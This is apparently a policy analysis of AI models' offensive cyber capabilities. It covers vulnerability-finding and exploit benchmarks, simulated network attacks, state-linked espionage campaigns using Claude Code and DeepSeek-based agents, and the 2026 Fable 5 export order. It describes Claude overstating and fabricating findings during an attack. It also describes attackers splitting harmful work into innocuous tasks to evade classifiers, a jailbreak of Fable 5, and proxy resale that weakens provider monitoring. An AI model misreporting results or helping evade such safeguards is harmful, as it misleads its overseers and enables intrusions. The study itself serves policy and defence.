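"Partial" means a run identified the right area but not the flaw itself. In wolfSSL, for example, the best run reported a missing check but misidentified which one, and so got the consequences wrong.

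Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs but never mentioned the right function in Semgrep's eight. If the set-up made no difference, the chance of all three successes falling in Vidoc's runs would be 1 in 165. Vidoc counted a run as a success if any one of many copies reported the flaw, while Semgrep required it at the top of a single answer. Grading can't explain the whole difference, though, because Opus 4.6 didn't mention the function at all in Semgrep's runs. Splitting up the file probably helped a great deal, which supports Fort's argument that a scaffold can isolate code without a person who already knows where the flaw is.

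Vidoc still chose the file. It says scanning each file costs under $30, but at $30 a file, scanning a kernel of 35,000 files would cost about $1 million, so somebody would have to decide which files to examine. The Botan prompt also named one other file to consult. Vidoc says the line ranges in its prompts came from the model's own plan, but doesn't explain where the name of the other file came from.

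Vidoc also does not say how many false alarms there were, which is a larger omission. When 42 copies of a model each look for a flaw in a different part of one file, a few are likely to report one that isn't there. Vidoc acknowledges that checking and ranking the results is the hard part, which is also the service it sells. It did not try to build any exploits.

### A cheap scanner on an entire kernel

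AISLE's second test also removed the choice of file. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a small open-source scanner that feeds every file in a program to a cheap model. In one call, the model writes a security briefing on the file, and in a second, it uses the briefing to look for flaws. It then reviews each finding over several rounds, using text searches of the whole program, and decides in a final call whether to keep the finding. The model can't run code or choose where to look next.

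Fort first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. He ran each of six models three times on the flawed version and three times on the repaired one.

| Model | Flaw detected | Repaired flaw not reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b (open-weight) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B (open-weight) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b (open-weight) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
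| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b had raised a false alarm on the repaired function in all three of Fort's earlier single-call runs. It raised none inside the scanner, though it missed the real flaw once. The extra rounds of review may have supplied some of the judgement that the model lacked. However, Fort counted only reports of this flaw, so a run could have raised false alarms about the rest of the file and still passed.

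The scaffold also contributed expertise, because its prompts contain worked examples of common memory errors in C and C++, the kind of flaw Anthropic found in FreeBSD. The scanner did much worse on 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL. It reliably detected only a handful, and some of the others were not found by any model.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano. The scan took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort's team, helped by AI coding assistants, examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several bugs to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one in the network file-sharing code, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing another, a memory error about 26 years old. All of AISLE's work that weekend, including a scan of the OpenBSD kernel, cost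 under $100.

This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new bugs in a large, well-maintained program without anyone choosing the code, but weaker evidence that the model could have replaced Mythos Preview. Fort argues that scanning the whole kernel would have turned up Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw, because the scanner treats every file separately. That is true of detection, but the scanner's report of the flaw would also have had to rank among the top 30 or 40 out of hundreds, and he did not test whether it would. He also doesn't say how many of the findings his team examined were real. The 26-year-old error was new to FreeBSD, but Anthropic, which had disclosed very few of its finds, may have found it too.

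The next table sets out who performed each step in these tests and in Anthropic's original search.

| Step | Semgrep | Vidoc Security | AISLE's kernel scan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing files | testers | testers | scaffold fed in every file | model rated files |
| Narrowing down within a file | model | model planned, scaffold assigned chunks | model | model |
| Detection | model | model | model, with a briefing and examples | model, which could run the program |
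| Triage | testers knew the answer | testers knew the answer | model, then coding assistants and people | model and crash-checking tools, then people |
| Exploit construction | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted | model |

### Discovery on equal terms

A tester has to hold the code, scaffold and budget fixed to find out what the model itself adds. Anthropic did something close to this with about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a public programme that tests software by feeding it random input. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where outside data enters these programs. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash in each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next.

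Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none above. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. It caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as either predecessor, but it was the only model to take full control of a target. A model must find a flaw and trigger it to cause a crash, so the number of minor crashes is a rough measure of discovery. The results come from Anthropic's own private test, cover only Anthropic's models, and provide little evidence about flaws that don't cause crashes.

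Epoch AI was confident of a large advance only in exploitation. It had no benchmark hard enough to measure discovery, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But the rise may partly reflect extra spending, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

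Epoch AI also considers curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that earlier tools were already very good, which seems right. It's harder to conclude from curl that Mythos Preview is no better, because if the earlier scanners had left few flaws, even a much better one would have found few.

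Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) is a larger comparison. It tested 17 configurations on one kind of logic error, in which a program returns a record without checking that the user is entitled to see it. The four codebases contained 144 confirmed examples. Mythos found 20 (13.9%) and ranked 15th. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found up to 24.4%. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, found 16.0%, only three more flaws than Mythos.

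This result is weaker evidence about the model than the ranking suggests. Semgrep could test Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models ran with a standard prompt. Semgrep also scored Mythos differently. When it ran a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in three scaffolds, the share of flaws found varied 6.5-fold, a larger spread than between any two of the models with the standard prompt. The comparison suggests that a buyer of Anthropic's product could do better elsewhere on this kind of flaw, but it isn't enough to establish whether Mythos itself is worse at finding it.

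### Working exploits

The evidence on exploit construction is better, because testers can give every model the same known flaw and check automatically whether the exploit works. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. The models attacked a copy of part of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that normally contains a successful attack, so the counts don't show how many exploits would have worked on a user's computer.

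Two benchmarks from academic researchers test the same step more broadly. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, and leaves V8's own sandbox in place. Each model gets the flawed program and the patch, with the same scaffold and a limit of 300 turns. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution, meaning that it could run any program inside the engine's process, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard scaffold, though one succeeded on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold.

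ExploitGym gives models up to two hours to exploit each of 898 flaws in browser, operating-system and other software. In the main test, its developers switched off the standard defences. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if exploits of other flaws in the same programs also count. Many of the 898 flaws may not be exploitable. Epoch AI uses the developers' estimate to put the achievable maximum at about 584, so Mythos Preview's 157 is roughly 27% of the maximum.

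Mythos Preview's lead varies by test. It is about ninetyfold in Firefox, tenfold in ExploitGym and sixfold in ExploitGym with any flaw allowed. In a test with 12 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain), each model had to find the flaw as well as exploit it. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next best of Anthropic's models. Anthropic ran its own models, but the developers of ExploitBench checked its results on that benchmark. Semgrep, which has a competing product, also says in *Mythos* that the model advanced most in exploit construction.

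Open-weight models remained far behind on this step in the summer of 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes that test AI models, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. Zero out of 41 is consistent with a true success rate of up to 7%. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure what they could do. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the work.

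### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test how well models carry out a long attack. It has about 20 machines, and a full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. It must find and use a route the designers deliberately left open. This tests chaining in a broad sense, across many machines instead of within one program.

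| Model | Tested or reported | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | mid-2026 | none reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it not long after, in two of ten attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and AISI soon raised the figure to three. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower,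 a second network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise ranking, and two equally good models could easily differ by three completions. The average number of steps is more informative because it also uses the failed attempts. By July the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps and completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, averaged 17 steps, roughly matching Opus 4.6, the second-best model in April's test.

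A small difference in reliability at each step could produce most of this gap. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one chance at each, it would need to succeed at each step 93% of the time to complete one attack in ten, and 98% of the time to complete six in ten. By the retry formula, an attacker would need 22 attempts at Kimi K3's measured rate for a 90% chance of at least one complete attack, and three attempts at a rate of six in ten. On this network the extra attempts use only time and tokens, because nobody is watching and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

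Open-weight models seem to be further behind on long attacks than on single tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, a long attack, it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. This matters to a regulator because a better scaffold might help with the second problem. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. An attempt that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

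A later comparison shows a smaller gap. According to *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report published by the-geek.ru in November 2026, the company Vals tested models on two simulated corporate networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model. The percentages count individual tasks, and a model can complete most of an attack's tasks without finishing the attack, so the result doesn't contradict the larger gap in complete attacks on The Last Ones.

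Meanwhile the best closed models were solving a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted route. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

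The test was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error let the models reach protected parts of the network from the start. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team to respond, and the testers had turned off one standard Windows defence for technical reasons. As far as the reports indicate, all three models benefited from the error, so it doesn't explain why two succeeded and one failed. AISI has published results on this network only for OpenAI's models, so they don't show how an open-weight model would do.

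### The lead at each step

Triage is the step with the least direct evidence. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. But in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), companies that used it said they still needed experienced researchers to separate exploitable flaws from noise. XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, found that the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. In Semgrep's August comparison, 80% of Mythos's reports were correct, which placed it fifth of 17, behind GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model that made few reports.

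| Step | Lead of the top tier over substitutes | Quality of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | none measured | no fair test: nobody has run Mythos Preview and a cheap model over the same codebase with the same budget |
| Detection | little or none for some plain flaws, unclear for subtle ones | poor: hints, scaffolds and number of attempts all differed |
| Triage | possibly fewer false alarms | poor: mostly users' reports, with no common test |
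| Exploit construction | large: about 20 of 41 full exploits, against none for Kimi K3 | good for the model working alone on known flaws |
| Chaining | substantial: 6 or 7 complete attacks in 10, against 1 for Kimi K3 | fair: same network and token limit, but few attempts and no defenders |

Mythos Preview's two clear leads are over other models working alone. For an attacker who employs skilled people, the best substitute at exploit construction may be a person, so the model mainly saves time and labour. But Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The marginal uplift is much greater for people like them, because they have no comparable substitute.

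None of these tests measured a mixed pipeline either, in which an attacker uses a free model to scan for and detect flaws and saves a stronger model or a specialist for the few worth exploiting. AISLE's kernel scan came closest. A cheap model did the search, and coding assistants and people did the final review, but the scan stopped before exploitation. If the combination works, withholding the top tier would barely affect the attacker's search, and its effect would depend on whether the attacker could find another supplier for the last two steps.

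## The 2025 espionage campaign: a model working with ordinary hacking tools

Attackers were running mixed pipelines against real organisations months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. The main public account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November. The group used Claude Code, a coding agent that lets Anthropic's Claude models run commands and operate other software.

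GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical (hands-on) work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

### Who did what

| Stage | What the model did | What people decided |
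|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | very little | which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | mapped systems and looked for possible flaws, at several targets at once | no decisions reported |
| Exploitation | identified flaws, wrote attack code and tested it | whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| Moving through the network | collected passwords and other credentials and tested where they worked | whether to use them, and on which sensitive systems |
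| Taking data | searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | what to take and keep |
| Record-keeping | documented each stage so that others could resume the work | no decisions reported |

In one of Anthropic's two examples, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw and getting into a network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, the model spent two to six hours on a database and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. If the operator's shortest times match the model's shortest times, and the longest match the longest, the operator accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the working time. Anthropic's estimate for the whole operation is much higher, probably because it includes other human work, such as setting up each campaign.

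The group mostly used open-source network scanners, password crackers, and programs for attacking databases and analysing software, all of which security professionals use for legitimate tests. Anthropic found little custom malware or advanced exploit development. No government could have stopped the campaign by withholding these tools, because copies are widely available.

The operators built their own scaffold to connect the model to the tools. It divided each attack among several copies of the model, recorded their progress and combined their results over several days. The operators gave the model the harmful work as separate tasks that each looked harmless, so a safety classifier that examines one request at a time could miss an attack that is obvious from the whole series of requests.

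It is hard to tell how much of the planning came from the model and how much from the scaffold. Anthropic writes that the scaffold used Claude to break attacks into tasks, but also that the scaffold's own logic moved the operation from one phase to the next. If the scaffold did most of the planning, the operators could have replaced Claude with any model able to carry out the individual tasks. If Claude did most of it, a substitute would also have needed to keep track of a long attack, which open-weight models still had difficulty doing on AISI's simulated network in 2026.

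GTG-1002 was well resourced, so it might also have been able to use people in place of the model. If Anthropic's percentages measure labour that people would otherwise have done, the same staff without the model could have handled only a tenth to a fifth as much work, or three to six targets instead of 30. On this reading, the model mainly increased the number of organisations the group could attack at once.

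### The model's mistakes

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Testing a password from the model's output on a live network risks alerting the defender, and checking whether a stolen document is valuable may require someone who knows the subject. Anthropic does not report how often the model was wrong or how long people spent checking its output, so it is hard to tell how much labour the group saved.

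### How far to trust the account

Outsiders can verify little of Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file names, that other defenders could search for in their own records. It also had a commercial interest in the lesson it drew, which was that security teams should adopt AI. But the report describes serious misuse of Anthropic's own product and acknowledges the product's errors.

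The evidence for the model's autonomy is partly indirect. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. That is too fast for a person to have entered each command by hand, but an ordinary script can match it, so the speed does not show whether the model or the scaffold chose what to do next.

Anthropic calls the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group, commenting on a different campaign a year later, saw no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. This doesn't contradict the details of Anthropic's account, in which people approved every major escalation, but it is a reason not to read too much into the headline claim.

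There is also some evidence that agents working alone do worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes an attacker whom researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks studied in 2026. His agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, tried to exploit three known flaws by itself and failed each time. Working by hand on other flaws, he stole data through one and ran commands through another. The comparison is weak because the targets' settings blocked the agent's attacks, and a person might have failed there too.

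The security company CrowdStrike has since found other attackers using Claude Code in much the same way. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, a Russian-language news report, summarises CrowdStrike's findings on four campaigns from May to August 2026. One Russian-speaking group could start a seven-stage process with a single command. An attacker in Indonesia compromised several government domains, although he had limited technical skill and sometimes had to push the model to keep trying. These cases make Anthropic's general description of GTG-1002's operation more believable, though they do not confirm its details.

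### What Anthropic could see and stop

GTG-1002 did not need access to a restricted tier, because Claude Code was generally available. Anthropic does not say which version of Claude the group used. A restriction set at the level of Mythos Preview, or of the later tier reserved for Mythos 5, would not have covered any model on public sale in September 2025. A rule against whichever models were strongest at the time might have covered the one the group used, but only by taking a coding product away from its ordinary users. The campaign also made little use of advanced exploit development, the step where Mythos Preview later had its clearest lead.

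Anthropic could act because the group had only hosted access to the model, which ran on servers the company controlled. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, its investigators traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse.

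Anthropic could see requests about many targets and the model's analysis of stolen data, while a company under attack could see only its own network. Anthropic could therefore warn organisations that might not have noticed an intrusion.

But Anthropic detected the campaign only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Banning an account cuts off the attacker's access to the model but doesn't remove the attacker from a victim's network, and Anthropic found evidence that the operators had passed their network access to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic also could not see whether the group was using other models.

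Provider monitoring is weaker when attackers use someone else's account. One of the attackers in CrowdStrike's four cases, probably a Chinese speaker, reached Claude through a Chinese proxy service. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab on a thriving trade in such services, some of which resell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Anthropic can still inspect these requests, but it learns less from the account about who sent them, and a banned user can buy access from another reseller.

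### A DeepSeek model in 14 countries

In October 2026 CrowdStrike disclosed a larger campaign that ran mostly on a Chinese model. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to Vapor Panda, a group CrowdStrike links to China. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source scaffold for penetration testing, with DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Over 11 days they targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

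| | GTG-1002 | Vapor Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | about 30 | more than 200 |
| Successful intrusions | a handful | nine confirmed, about 140 on a looser count |
| Main model | Claude | DeepSeek |
| Where it ran | Anthropic's hosted service | not established |
| Scaffold | built by the operators | ARTEX, open-source |
| Who reported the campaign | the model's provider | a security company |
| Status when reported | accounts banned | still active |

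CrowdStrike confirmed that Vapor Panda had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) says the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, but that count includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 70%, too wide a range for a useful comparison with GTG-1002.

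The division of labour was similar. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that a main agent passed work to planning and worker agents, which shared a record of what they had learned. The agents scanned networks, broke in, collected credentials and tried another route when one failed. The human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. The Vanguard USA reports that the system could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person typing. Many of those commands may have achieved nothing. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's judgement that the method probably lets one operator attack more targets, with a wider range of techniques, than manual work.

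In at least one case, an attack on a Greek government body described by Help Net Security, the operator also gave the agent a copy of the organisation's directory from 2022. It contained keys that nobody appeared to have changed since, and the agent used them to read officials' email. This required no unknown flaw or new exploit, so restricting the best model for building exploits would not have blocked it.

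The campaign also appears to have been cheap to run. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the average prices AISI paid in its network tests, that would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are rough because Vapor Panda may have used another version of DeepSeek and paid different prices.

It is unclear whether the attackers ran DeepSeek on their own computers. CrowdStrike refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", which may suggest a paid service, but DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models. If DeepSeek hosted the model, it could in principle have watched the activity and closed the accounts, as Anthropic did. But DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so an American access rule would not have applied to it directly. If the attackers ran the model themselves, no model provider could have seen the requests,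 although a cloud company renting them the computers might have noticed suspicious activity.

A smaller campaign gives a better example of a model under the attackers' control. According to Help Net Security, the security company Kaspersky found attackers using a model on their own server against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand. After installing the agent, they took three to four days to gain control of administrator accounts for the whole network.

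Unlike Anthropic with GTG-1002, CrowdStrike learned of Vapor Panda's operation from the attackers' own server. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the server intermittently exposed its tools, target files and records of the agents' work, and that CrowdStrike recovered some of those records. A more careful group would have left less to find, and CrowdStrike, unlike Anthropic, had no account it could close. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks, and Bot Mutiny found no confirmation from a government or victim, but CrowdStrike published technical indicators that other defenders can check.

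The campaign is good evidence that attackers can run espionage on this scale without relying mainly on an American model. It does not show that DeepSeek matches the strongest models, because the unidentified second model may have done some of the harder work and nobody tested a stronger model on the same targets. The comparison with GTG-1002 does not show this either, because AI models improved in the year between the two campaigns.

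Attackers can also change models without replacing the rest of the pipeline. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many other providers, according to iTnews. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes a November 2026 alert in which the FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attackers' systems. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing.

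The scaffold was no easier to withdraw. Its developer took down the original code on October 8, nine days before Vapor Panda's campaign began, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

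## Mythos 5 and Fable 5: two access tiers and the June 2026 export order

Nobody could recall ARTEX once copies were in circulation. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's newest models were available only through hosted access. When the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users, the models became unavailable to everyone within five hours. The order was a direct test of a restriction on a model tier, and the company and the government disagreed about whether it prevented anything.

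### One model in two forms

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026, at the same price. According to the launch announcement, Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was at first available only to members of Project Glasswing.

In April, Anthropic gave these defenders and maintainers of critical software Mythos Preview and said it hoped to offer equally strong models to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Fable 5 was its attempt to do so. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, at less than half the price. The company planned to add members in consultation with the US government, and later to let security organisations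 apply through a broader programme.

The most important safeguards on Fable 5 are its safety classifiers. They include classifiers for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, like GTG-1002's.

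OpenAI divided access in a similar way with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It said that the public version would refuse advanced cyber requests and that only a small group of testers would have the model's full cyber capabilities. It planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

After the models returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It divides cybersecurity work into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

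| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, other malware, removing stolen data | block |
| High-risk dual use | exploit construction, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | allow many requests, block a large fraction |
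| Benign | installing patches, analysing logs, security training | allow, with some blocked by mistake |

This is more selective than withholding a whole tier. Exploit construction, where the top tier has its largest measured lead, is blocked for everyone outside the trusted group. Much of detection stays available, and cheap models can often do it too. An attacker with a mixed pipeline could still use Fable 5 for permitted work but would need another supplier for the blocked steps. Open-weight substitutes for exploit construction were still poor in the summer of 2026.

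Anthropic's rule for detection depends on marginal uplift. Fable 5 should help find flaws that many other models could find, but not flaws that only it could find. This is sensible in principle but hard to enforce, because nobody knows which flaws the code contains when a request arrives. The classifiers have to rely on the request alone or wait to check the answer. The right boundary also moves whenever another developer releases a better model.

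### The safety margin

A classifier can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, and making the first mistake rarer usually makes the second more common. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The company calls these requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from a minor bypass, or jailbreak, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only the probably harmless requests in the margin.

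At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Attackers are rare, so nearly all of those interruptions probably affected legitimate users. For example, if the safeguards trigger in 40,000 of a million sessions, and 100 of the million belong to attackers, then 99.75% of the interrupted sessions are legitimate even if the classifiers catch every attacker.

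The average also doesn't show how unevenly the interruptions are spread across users. Most people who use a chatbot never ask about software flaws, so someone who does security work all day probably has far more than 5% of their sessions interrupted. An answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal, but that person still can't use the stronger model for the work where it is most useful.

Anthropic had evidence before launch that the barrier was strong. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks when the classifiers were on and nobody was trying to evade them. In a bug bounty, which pays people to find faults, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour). However, the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. In its safety report on the two models, Anthropic concluded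 that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

### The order and its reversal

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the White House that users can bypass Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
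| June 26 | Commerce allows approved organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to general use |

Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Administration officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

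The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to the models, wherever that person was. This included foreigners inside the United States, such as Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

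The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., three days after its release. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users.

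Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the first, narrow relaxation of the restrictions, a letter of June 26 that let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick could change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. For four days, therefore, the government allowed some access to Mythos 5, the form of the model with fewer safeguards, but no foreign access to Fable 5, the form with more. This is consistent if the government's concern was who used the model, since it had approved the users of Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was open to anyone.

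OpenAI faced similar limits. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the company released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day of the letter. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI had delayed the full launch at the government's request. A June 2 executive order had called for a formal process to assess models' cyber capabilities, but agencies had not yet set it up when these decisions were made.

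### The government's reasons

Lutnick's first letter gave no reason for the restriction. The public explanation came mostly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and from unnamed officials.

Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks said Amodei refused. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks said the administration had issued the order reluctantly, hoped Fable 5 would return soon, and denied that the order was connected to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A senior official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours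 to work with us".

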